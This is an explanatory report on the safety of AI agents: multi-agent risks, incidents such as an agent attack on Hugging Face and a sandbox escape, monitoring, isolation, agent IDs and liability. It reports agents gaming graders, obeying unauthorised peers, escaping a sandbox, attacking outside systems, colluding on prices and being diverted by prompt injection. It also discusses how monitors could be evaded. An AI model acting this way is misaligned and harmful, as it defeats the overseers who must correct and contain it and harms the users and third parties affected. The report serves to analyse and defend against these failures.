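The code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to its whole database. Wiz found the key within minutes. According to Fortune, anyone who used the key could read thousands of private messages and over 35,000 email addresses, and copy the access keys of 1.5 million agents. Wiz told Moltbook and helped it fix the problem.

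Most dangerously, outsiders could change the database as well as read it. An attacker could have added a prompt injection to a popular post, and every agent that read the post would have received it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* adds that a stolen key would have let an attacker act as the agent it belonged to. Owners who set up their agents carefully could still have been exposed, because the flaw was in a website they all used.

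*When Agents Talk* describes how some people got past the site's checks without needing the flaw and ran large campaigns of spam and hidden instructions aimed at agents.

Moltbook's posts may affect agents that never visit it, because developers train models on text from the web. *The Moltbook Files* reports that when researchers trained a model further on Moltbook posts, its alignment scores fell to between 70% and 80%, and it did worse on a test of factual accuracy. Developers can easily filter out Moltbook, but agents' posts on ordinary websites are harder to recognise.

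Meta bought Moltbook in March. The IBM podcast episode *AI code security* discussed the purchase as a move into infrastructure for shopping by agents. Meta launched Muse six months after the purchase.

### What Muse and Dots may do

Muse and Dots are much more carefully built than the agents on Moltbook. Both can read, search and draft without being asked, but they check with the user before actions such as making a purchase. A Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, as Wright (2026) reports in *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid of Its AI*.

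OpenAI has also trained Dots not to do certain things, such as change a password or move money between accounts. This is a weaker safeguard than withholding permission. A Dot that lacks permission to transfer money can't do it however badly its model behaves, whereas a trained refusal depends on the model recognising the situation. The Mythos 5 agent in the British test shows the risk of relying on trained refusals, since the same model could explain that an attack was wrong and still carry it out.

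The public record of mistakes is short. Wright mentions several embarrassing ones by Muse in its first three weeks, including reportedly giving out a user's home address without his permission. An agent can't always refuse to share an address, because almost every delivery needs one. It has to judge who is asking and why, which the agents in Agents of Chaos often did badly.

A handful of reports among millions of users is not enough to estimate how often agents fail. The reports probably also overrepresent mistakes that users can see. A wrong purchase appears on a card statement, but someone whose agent tells a stranger where they live may never find out.

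### How harm can arise when no agent is at fault

Approval steps and trained refusals apply to one agent at a time. In 2025 Google DeepMind named a separate category of "structural risks", in which interactions between agents cause harm and no single system is at fault, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). The most detailed account of such risks is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, which distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail.

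**Miscoordination** happens when agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. Suppose a couple have accidentally booked the same hotel twice. One partner's agent notices and cancels one booking while the other partner's agent cancels the other booking, leaving the couple with no room.

In **conflict**, agents pursue different goals and competing makes everyone worse off. For example, thousands of agents trying to buy the same concert tickets might send so many requests that the website crashes. In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva describe a much more serious version, in which one country's agents attack computer networks and another's defend them. Both sets of agents learn that aggression works, and the conflict escalates without either government choosing it.

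In **collusion**, agents cooperate when people would prefer them to compete, for instance by keeping prices high.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that make these failures more likely. The examples in the table are mostly hypothetical.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A buyer's agent can't tell whether a seller's agent is hiding a fault in a used car |
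| Network effects | One widely read agent repeats a false claim, and thousands of others pick it up |
| Selection pressures | People keep the agents that get the best deals, including those that bluff |
| Destabilising dynamics | In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology book cost more than $23 million |
| Commitment and trust | Two agents could both gain from a trade, but neither can prove that it will keep its side |
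| Emergent agency | A group of specialised agents can do something dangerous that none of them could do alone |
| Multi-agent security | A malicious message tells each agent that reads it to forward it |

Emergent agency is the most speculative of these. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that human-level general ability might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, before any single model has it. If so, tests of individual models could miss it. OpenAI's agents came closest to this when they divided up the attack on Hugging Face, though each was already a capable hacker.

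Bariach and Law (2026) conclude in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that safety will depend on the environment agents share as well as on each model's good behaviour.

### A false report about an airline

The following example shows how sensible decisions can add up to a bad result. The airline and all the figures are invented.

Suppose 100,000 people hold $300 tickets with a small airline, and all use personal agents that run on the same model. Cancelling costs $30, so each would get $270 back. If the airline goes bankrupt, they get nothing. Then a fake news article says the airline is close to bankruptcy.

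1. The agents read the article within an hour. They share a model and are reading the same text, so they all put the chance of bankruptcy at about 15%.
2. Each agent works out that keeping the ticket means an expected loss of 15% × $300 = $45. This is more than the $30 fee, so it recommends cancelling.
3. The agents ask their users, and 80% approve.
4. The airline now owes 80,000 × $270 = $21.6 million. It has $20 million in cash, so it delays some refunds.
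5. Real news sites report the delay. The agents of the other 20,000 customers now have better evidence that the airline is in trouble, and they recommend cancelling too.

The false report has made itself true, as happens in a bank run. People have caused many bank runs without AI, but they differ in what they read, how they judge it and how quickly they act. If only one customer in ten had cancelled, the airline would have paid out $2.7 million, and the article would soon have looked false.

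Each agent in this example worked properly. It read the news, did the sum correctly and asked for permission, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem. Requiring user approval doesn't help either, because each user sees only one reasonable recommendation and doesn't know that 100,000 people are getting it at the same moment.

The example leaves out some real protections. Refunds usually take days, which would give the airline time to deny the story and borrow money. A good agent might also look for a second source before recommending anything, though this would help less if the second source had copied the first. Agents built on different models would make somewhat different estimates, but with a threshold of 10% and an alarming article, most might still recommend cancelling.

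### The flash crash

Something similar has happened with much simpler software. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the American stock market fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The SIPRI essay puts the cost at about $1 trillion, but that was the fall in the market value of shares before the recovery, so actual losses were far smaller.

The SEC and the CFTC, the American regulators that investigated, traced the crash to an automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The seller's program was set to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. Many of the buyers were high-speed trading programs, which soon tried to resell the contracts, largely to one another. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster.

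At the worst point, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Buyers withdrew from other markets too, and a few shares briefly traded at one cent or $100,000.

The exchange's systems ended the fall by automatically stopping trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices began to recover when trading resumed, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the strangest trades.

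Experts still disagree about how much the large sale mattered. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders that day intending to cancel them. Whichever trigger mattered most, the programs' reactions to each other made the fall much worse.

Personal agents are unlikely to crash the stock market in this way soon, because they act more slowly and most of them are shopping or answering email. The way the crash ended is more relevant to them. A single exchange could see all the trading in those futures and had the power to stop it. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares as well. Nobody can see what all personal agents are doing, and Meta can pause Muse but not Dots.

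### Agents in experimental markets

Researchers have tested whether agents collude in small artificial markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices and sales but could not talk to each other. In the basic version, each product cost $1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.93.

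The agents charged more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to collude. The wording of their instructions greatly affected prices, which were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a rival usually sells more. A shop owner could cause collusion by accident with instructions that only mention profit. This would be hard to prosecute, because competition law generally requires an agreement between rivals, and here there was none.

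Agents that can talk to each other may go further. Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run store in San Francisco, had several models run competing vending machines in a simulation and told them to do whatever it took to make money. In early 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices by email and persuaded its three rivals to charge $2.50 for most items and $3 for water. This shows that a model can organise a cartel, but it was a single simulated market with an instruction that practically encouraged bad behaviour, so it can't be used to estimate how often models would do this.

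In Magentic Marketplace, a Microsoft test published in late 2025, a hundred customer agents looked for restaurants and home repairs, and 300 business agents replied with offers. The customer agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality. If real agents shop like this, businesses will have a reason to spend on speed instead of better food or repairs.

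The researchers also had some businesses cheat, using fake credentials, false claims of popularity and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics. Prompt injection led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send all of their payments to the dishonest businesses.

All these models are now old, and newer ones resist known tricks better. But better models may not collude less, because noticing that a price war would hurt both sides takes some skill. The experiments also had far fewer agents than a real market. More sellers usually make collusion harder, unless most of them use the same model and reason in the same way.

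### What DeepMind has said about large-scale deployment

In June 2026, Montti (2026) reported that a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind had said any system at scale will naturally fail. The article's headline, *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today*, makes a much stronger claim. The remark seems to come from a DeepMind podcast episode from the day before, *When millions of AI agents meet*. moon.fm (2026) lists the episode's topics, which include security, delegation between agents and "cognitive monoculture", meaning too many agents thinking alike.

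Banks and power grids also fail, and people still use them. The scientist's remark is a good reason to prepare for failures, but it is not a judgement that today's agents are too dangerous to release.

DeepMind had made a stronger statement in writing two weeks earlier. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), it said that the complexity of agents' interactions was "outpacing existing safety models". It also wrote that new collective behaviour can emerge suddenly and that "we lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor these transitions." An announcement of research funding naturally stresses the need for research, but DeepMind's parent company, Google, also builds agents, so DeepMind had little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

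DeepMind and its partners offered up to $10 million for this work and expected to choose the recipients in autumn 2026. Meta and OpenAI released personal agents to the public that same season, and Muse had about 10 million accounts by October, so the research will come after the deployment it is meant to inform.

### Handing over decisions a little at a time

Everything so far in this section could happen in a day. Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues describe a much slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they can't ignore what these people want for long.

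If AI can do the work more cheaply, this dependence weakens. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to a competitor that doesn't, and a country that holds back may fear falling behind its rivals. Changes in one area also make changes in other areas harder to resist. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI can use it to lobby against limits on AI. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices would have less and less effect.

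All this could happen even if each agent does exactly what its operator asks, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems would not be enough.

Personal agents are a small example of how a reversible choice can become permanent. Today, someone who lets an agent handle their refunds can stop at any time. Suppose that in ten years most customers use agents, and shops have closed their phone lines and replaced their help pages with systems that only agents can use. The same person could still switch off the agent, but would then have no practical way to get a refund. This could happen without any customer choosing it or any shop acting unreasonably.

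The main reply is that companies, users and the law limit how much people delegate to agents. Companies have to pay when their agents make expensive mistakes. Users can delete an agent they don't trust, and most people who set up Muse were not using it every day. Legislators can reserve certain decisions for people, as they already do in parts of medicine and criminal justice. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions adopt technology slowly also supports this reply.

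This reply is convincing for the next few years, particularly where mistakes are serious and easy to trace. It is less convincing over decades, because the companies and users who set these limits also gain from relaxing them. OpenAI first offered Dots to large organisations as an optional trial, then switched them on by default two months later. A person can also remain formally in charge while approving whatever the agent suggests, and no one could tell this from usage figures.

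Better evidence would come from cases where people tried to take a decision back from an agent. The worry is premature if companies that give up on an agent can easily return to human staff, but it deserves more attention if nobody remembers how to do the work, even if the agent never did anything wrong.

Structural harms were still mostly theoretical in March 2026, and the incidents since then have done little to change that, because the attack on Hugging Face and the British test both involved individual agents clearly breaking rules. The best real examples of harm from interaction, the flash crash and the rent-setting algorithm, involve older and simpler software. They show that such harm can happen, but not how large it would be with millions of language models.

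## Safeguards inside AI companies: training, monitoring and isolation

No single company can prevent harm that arises from interactions between different companies' agents, but the attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, which had trained the models, built their sandbox and chosen what to monitor. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced its first changes on August 18, 2026, and said it was also rewriting its main security document, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* described the changes in detail eight days later, when some were still in progress.

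| What went wrong | What OpenAI is changing |
|---|---|
| Agents with impossible tasks turned to cheating | Training rewards agents for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely |
| Agents obeyed other agents that had no authority over them | Training teaches agents to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Agents drifted from their own tasks into attacking other systems | Training includes long tasks in which agents find passwords, new tools or persuasive peers and must stay within their permissions |
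| A shared software service gave agents a way out of the sandbox | Several separate layers of isolation surround risky code |
| No monitor read the agents' reasoning during the tests | A monitor reads it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests |
| Staff investigated an alert in June and let the test continue | Staff should pause the activity unless they can dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |

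### Training agents to stop

If an agent gets no points for admitting that a task is impossible, even a very unreliable cheat has a higher expected score. Suppose the grader instead gives *b* points for correctly reporting that a task is broken, while a successful cheat earns 1 point and a failed one earns nothing. Cheating then has the higher expected score only if its chance of fooling the grader is greater than *b*. With *b* = 0.5, an agent does better by reporting the broken task than by trying a cheat that works once in a thousand attempts.

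However, the grader has to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones. Suppose it wrongly accepts the agent's excuse on a hard but possible task with probability *m*. Giving up on such a task then earns *mb* on average. If *m* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, the average is 0.05, so training would favour quitting any task that the agent could solve less than 5% of the time. Those may be the tasks for which people most want a powerful agent.

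Even experts find it difficult to tell which tasks are solvable. ExploitGym estimates that at least 30% of its tasks are unsolvable, yet OpenAI's models had together produced correct answers to all but 22%. Either the estimate is too high or some of those answers came from cheating. OpenAI also wants graders to judge how an agent reached its answer, but concedes that the line between cheating and legitimate problem-solving is hard to draw, because users often want an agent to find clever shortcuts.

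Teaching agents to distrust one another has a similar drawback. OpenAI sells agents that work in teams, so it can't simply train them to ignore each other. It wants them to follow instructions sent through its official collaboration tool and to resist manipulation through unverified channels. In July, that would have meant treating "GO" on the message board as an unverified opinion rather than an instruction.

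Keeping an agent within its task for days is partly a problem of memory. When the record of its work grows too long, a summary replaces it, and the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, attribute destructive actions by real agents to this kind of omission, citing the case of Summer Yue, whose agent deleted her emails. Better training can't help a model follow an instruction it no longer receives, so the program running the agent has to store the user's limits separately and include them each time it calls the model.

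Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, told Ramesh for *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026) that OpenAI had relied on a judgement of the model's intent made at the start of the test. He thinks each new capability an agent acquires during a long task should prompt a fresh decision about which tools it can use and whether it should continue.

It will be hard to tell whether the new training works. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies may only be teaching their models to do well on alignment tests. Li and colleagues also ran 12 models through four safety tests and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models in the same order.

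In an early, discouraging result from the British institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried to attack outsiders far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did. But the new training may have come too late to affect Astra much, because OpenAI was already assessing the model by mid-August.

### Isolation in layers

The July sandbox blocked direct access to the internet, but the shared software service had its own internet access. OpenAI is now running risky code in separate virtual machines and restricting network access both around each sandbox and around the whole group of computers. It is also isolating or replacing the services that sandboxes share.

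Two layers of safeguards are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking each layer and the layers fail independently, it has a 0.01% chance of breaking both. If both depend on the same software, a single flaw may open both, keeping the chance close to 1%. Engineers also create gaps by accident when they change a system, so OpenAI plans to have its own models attack these defences regularly.

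### Reading the agents' reasoning

OpenAI monitors its agents' chains of thought in stages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, first flag suspicious activity. Automated investigators then examine the agent's reasoning, tool use and actions for signs of problems such as deception, cheating, data theft and sabotage.

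OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system finds something concerning. A severe alert pages them at any hour, and they then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Up to an hour could therefore pass before anyone pauses the agents. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents spent days working towards the break-in.

Catching a harmful payment or email an hour later is too late, so something has to check these actions before they happen. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends fixed checkpoints that allow, block or escalate each proposed action, because a model's arguments can't change a fixed rule. OpenAI offers a less rigid version in Codex, its coding agent, where a second model reviews actions that need special permission and either blocks risky ones or asks the user.

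The 30-minute limit helps mainly by changing what happens when staff are unsure. In June, they let the test continue. Under the new rule, a severe alert that turns out to be real should lead to a pause. But the June alert, which was about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network, might not have counted as severe. OpenAI was still working out its severity levels in August.

Chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. If graders reward reasoning that looks innocent, a model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its training had put this kind of pressure on its models' reasoning "quite a lot", in the words of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Even honest reasoning can mislead a monitor if the model has rationalized its behavior, as Mythos 5 did in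 the British test.

### Why tests in hindsight look too good

OpenAI gives two main pieces of evidence that its safeguards would have helped. The first comes from experiments in which the instructions and software used in its commercial products cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. In one part of its technical report, OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and credits the result to Codex, but elsewhere it credits ChatGPT. It does not give the attack rates before and after the reduction.

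Without those rates, the size of the remaining risk is unclear. About 700 agents took part in the July attack, so a hundredfold reduction would have left seven. Seven agents might have given up without others to work with, but it took only one to find the Hugging Face credentials and post them for the rest.

The second piece of evidence is that OpenAI's August monitoring system would have given more than a day's warning of the break-in. This is encouraging because it means the agents did not hide their plans well enough to escape a monitor. But the test probably overstates how well the monitor works, for several reasons.

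OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching the same kinds of behaviour, so testing them on that incident doesn't measure how well they would catch new kinds. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the kinds of misbehaviour its developers have studied and 50% of new kinds. A retrospective test would put its catch rate at 95%, but in the next incident the rate would be somewhere between 50% and 95%, depending on how much of the misbehaviour was new.

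False alarms matter too, but OpenAI did not report how many the monitor would have raised. It had launched tens of thousands of agents to practise hacking, so much harmless activity would have looked suspicious. If the monitor had flagged 1% of 30,000 agents, staff would have had 300 alerts to check. They might have found the important one a day earlier, or they might have started ignoring the alerts.

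The agents might also have behaved differently if they had known about the monitor, because they tried to fool a scorer, though they rarely tried to fool people. In a fairer test, a separate team would plant new kinds of misbehaviour among ordinary runs without telling the people who built the monitor. The team would then count both the misses and the false alarms.

Even a good monitor is useless where it isn't run, and gaps in coverage have been common. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the July hacking tests. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz also lists a case in which Anthropic's agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

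Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked for past incidents. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case turned up in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later, much wider search. A first scan covered 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. The result is reassuring about the transcripts Anthropic searched, though some of the models doing the checking were very similar to the models they checked.

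### Anthropic's team of a thousand agents

In November, Anthropic described running a large team of agents under tighter controls. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine with no internet access. The machine could connect to the outside only through a gateway, which passed requests to the model, a shared file store and a shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline.

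Unlike OpenAI's test agents, these agents had permission to communicate. They used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. An official channel gives agents less reason to build a secret one, and staff know where to look. But bad behaviour can still spread through it, as when DeepMind's mathematics agents learned to cheat from an official shared library. The gateway also needs strong protection, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared service that was supposed to be safe.

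The set-up is a good model for other companies, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well the set-up would work in a crisis like the one in July. Anthropic's agents repeated a task that others had already completed, starting with 47 proved lemmas from the earlier attempt. A computer checked each step of the proof, which made cheating difficult. The experiment therefore didn't test how agents behave when a task is impossible or the grader is easy to fool. Martin calls it a "toy experiment" and writes that no single layer of defence can contain a team of agents.

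Other work at Anthropic suggests that agents that behave well on their own can still behave badly in a group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. *Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* (2026) reports that an April study from the company found teams of agents to be more effective but less aligned than single agents. Monitors that check agents one at a time can also miss problems that arise in groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that Anthropic's monitoring failed in a 2025 espionage campaign in which the harmful work was spread across a group.

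### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic also publishes estimates of the danger from its models. In August it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

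Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

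This safety is less reassuring than the word "low" implies, because protection that comes from limited ability gets weaker with every release, whereas good monitoring might still work on next year's model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If AI speeds up that research, the limits on its abilities could disappear sooner.

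METR's conclusions are compatible with its finding earlier in the year, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. A few unauthorised agents fall far short of a catastrophe if staff can find and stop them.

The October review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Six METR staff now have nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk team, and the company has no veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

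### What monitoring would cost for millions of agents

A company can afford to monitor a few thousand test agents closely. The cost of monitoring personal agents depends on how much text they produce and which model reads it. The usage figures in this example are invented, but the price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens.

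Suppose 2.5 million agents are active each day and each produces a record of 200,000 tokens. Having Fable 5.2 read each record once would cost $1.60 per agent per day, or about $48 a month. That is more than double the price of OpenAI's $20 plan, which includes a Dot. The total for all the agents would be $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year.

Now suppose that a small classifier that costs a fiftieth as much reads everything and passes 2% of it to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts passed on about the same share. Each stage costs 3.2 cents per agent per day, so the total falls to about $2 a month per agent, or $58 million a year for all the agents. A company could afford that, and running its own models would cost it less than list price.

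Using the stronger model only on cases the classifier flags saves resources, but it makes the classifier much more important, because the cases it misses never reach the stronger model. If the classifier flags 80% of serious cases and the stronger model correctly identifies 90% of those, the system catches 72%.

Companies can add computers more easily than they can add people to check alerts. If one in 10,000 of a company's 2.5 million agents triggers an alert each day, there will be 250 alerts. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take about 16 people. If a shared flaw made 10,000 agents misbehave at once, checking them would take 5,000 hours, so the company would have to pause agents automatically and sort out the mistakes later. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. But a false alarm could stop a personal agent while it is rebooking a flight,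 after it has cancelled the old ticket and before it has bought a new one.

Monitoring everything a personal agent does means reading a record that includes its owner's email, purchases and perhaps medical appointments. Automated monitors make this less intrusive, but a person still has to look at the cases the monitors can't settle.

### Open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model does not get the developer's monitors, sandboxes or on-call staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that open-weight models rely on refusals for protection and remain highly vulnerable.

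Whoever runs the agent has to supply the remaining safeguards. A cloud company that hosts open-weight models could monitor its customers' agents, much as OpenAI monitors its own. People running agents on their own computers can add free safety models such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which developers tested at an event described in ROOST's *Open Collaboration in Action*. These models may help a small business that can't build its own monitor, though it would still need someone to respond to the alerts.

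These safeguards won't stop people who want their agents to cause harm, since those people won't install them. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of its July agents. Even the best safeguards inside OpenAI and Anthropic would then leave everyone else to defend against agents that neither company trained, monitors or can switch off.

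## Rules for agents in public use: identity, permissions, liability and law

The moderator of DseWiki had no way to tell whose agents were editing the site. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why an agent's owner is hard to identify. The person or website that an agent harms sees what it does, while the company hosting its model sees what the model reads and which account is paying. Neither can easily match its records with the other's. In July, Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the traffic attacking it that OpenAI was responsible.

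### Giving each agent an ID

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one user's running copy with its own history. Two people who use Muse would therefore have agents with different IDs. An aircraft's tail number similarly links one particular plane to its maintenance and incident records.

The ID would contain a unique identifier and links to other information. The paper suggests linking first to the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. An ordinary access key does part of this job, but it works for only one service, so it can't connect an agent's actions across websites.

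An agent's ID is useful only if others can check it. Someone might alter the ID while it is being sent, forge one in a company's name, or attach a real ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures, which websites already use, deal with the first two problems. Solving the third requires a way to tie the ID to each thing the agent sends.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes other systems that could use these IDs. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it, though the name need not be public. Certificates record claims about an agent, such as which tools it has, and their issuers can revoke them. Rollbacks undo an agent's actions.

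### One bad purchase, from order to refund

Suppose a user asks a personal agent to renew a software licence for $120, and every company involved uses agent IDs.

1. The company that runs the agent gave it an ID when the user set it up. The agent starts a sub-agent to find the cheapest seller, and the sub-agent gets its own ID with a link to the first.
2. The sub-agent reads a seller's page that contains a prompt injection, and prepares an order for $900 of gift cards for a stranger.
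3. The user approves the purchase, because the request names the shop but not the items.
4. The shop checks the signature on the ID, saves the ID with the order and emails the cards.
5. The user sees the charge and complains to the shop, which sends the ID to the company that runs the agent.
6. The company finds the prompt injection in its logs, follows the link to the main agent and pauses both.

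Each party has part of the record and can stop a different part of the activity.

| Party | What its record shows | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | The sub-agent's ID, the order and where the cards went | Further orders from this agent |
| Payment company | The amount and the user's permission to pay | All the agent's payments |
| Company that runs the agent | What the agent read, what it asked and whose account it used | The agent and its sub-agents |
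| User | The approval request and the card statement | The agent's access to the user's accounts |

Without the ID, the shop could block the customer's account, but the agent could carry on at the next shop. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that, unlike human agents, AI agents can keep detailed records of their work automatically, but it is difficult to get the right part of the record to someone who can act on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm less mature.

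### Who should pay

If nobody has used the gift cards, the shop can cancel them. Otherwise, someone loses $900. The agent can't pay, because it is not a legal entity, and whoever planted the hidden instructions may be impossible to find. That leaves the user, the shop, the company that runs the agent and the developer of its model, if that is a different company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that American law lets people dispute fraudulent credit card charges. However, it may be hard to call a purchase fraudulent when the user approved it.

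The way the law divides such losses affects how careful everyone is. Suppose that prompt injections cost the average user $5 a year. The company could prevent $3 of this with a check that costs $2 per user. The user could prevent a different $1.50 by reading every request properly, which takes effort worth $1. Both precautions are worth taking. If the company must cover a fixed share *s* of every loss, it saves money by adding the check only if

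3*s* > 2, or *s* > 67%

The user gains from reading the requests only if

1.5(1 − *s*) > 1, or *s* < 33%

No fixed split of losses gives both the user and the company enough reason to be careful. A rule based on what each side did would work better. The user could bear losses from approving a request that clearly showed the problem, and the company could bear losses that its check would have prevented. In the gift card example, the company would pay, because the request didn't show the items.

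Such a rule depends on reliable evidence of what the agent read and what it asked, which is a good reason to keep records even when everyone already knows whose agent it was. The same applies at work, where an employee may use an agent, a manager may review its actions, and their employer may share the blame.

Easy refunds have a similar problem. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that if someone else always undoes an agent's mistakes, developers have less reason to prevent them and users less reason to pay attention. It suggests offering rollbacks through insurance, with a premium or deductible so that users still bear some of the cost.

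### Where IDs fail

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no company to issue an ID for it. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a free service that would issue IDs automatically, as Let's Encrypt does with security certificates for websites. This would help honest people who run their own agents, but dishonest people could leave the ID off and have the agent use a website as a person would. Tests meant to tell people from programs are unreliable.

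Agents can also steal or share IDs. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used strangers' access keys and a Mythos 5 agent shared its GitHub login. If those credentials had been agent IDs, the records would have pointed to the wrong agent and perhaps the wrong owner. The paper therefore advises investigators not to rely on an ID as their only evidence, since an innocent user may not know how to show that the system failed. In September, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), published final guidance on protecting access tokens. This protection has become more urgent now that agents search for tokens.

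Certificates can mislead too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Research found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified.

### Tracing an agent that shows no ID

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to the account behind it without the agent's cooperation. If an agent is sending scam messages, for example, an authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, replies with a message containing a made-up reference code like RMA-7T4Q19. The agent passes the message to its model. The authorised body then asks the company hosting the model to search for the code in its logs from the few minutes around the reply, and a match identifies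 the account.

In tests, this method found nearly every agent whose operator wasn't trying to hide. A careful criminal could try to evade it with software that rewords each message before the model sees it. To counter this, the researchers hide the signal in the message's meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone. Removing that signal also removes information the agent needs, which makes the agent less effective at scamming people.

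The method covers open-weight models that customers rent from a hosting company, but not models that run entirely on the operator's own machines. Whoever uses it must also know which companies to ask. In July, Hugging Face could have left a code in a file that the attackers were reading, but OpenAI would have had to search the logs of its internal tests as well as its customers' logs. OpenAI did not make the connection until a week after the attack ended, so an answer within a day would have been a big improvement.

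### What tracing costs in privacy

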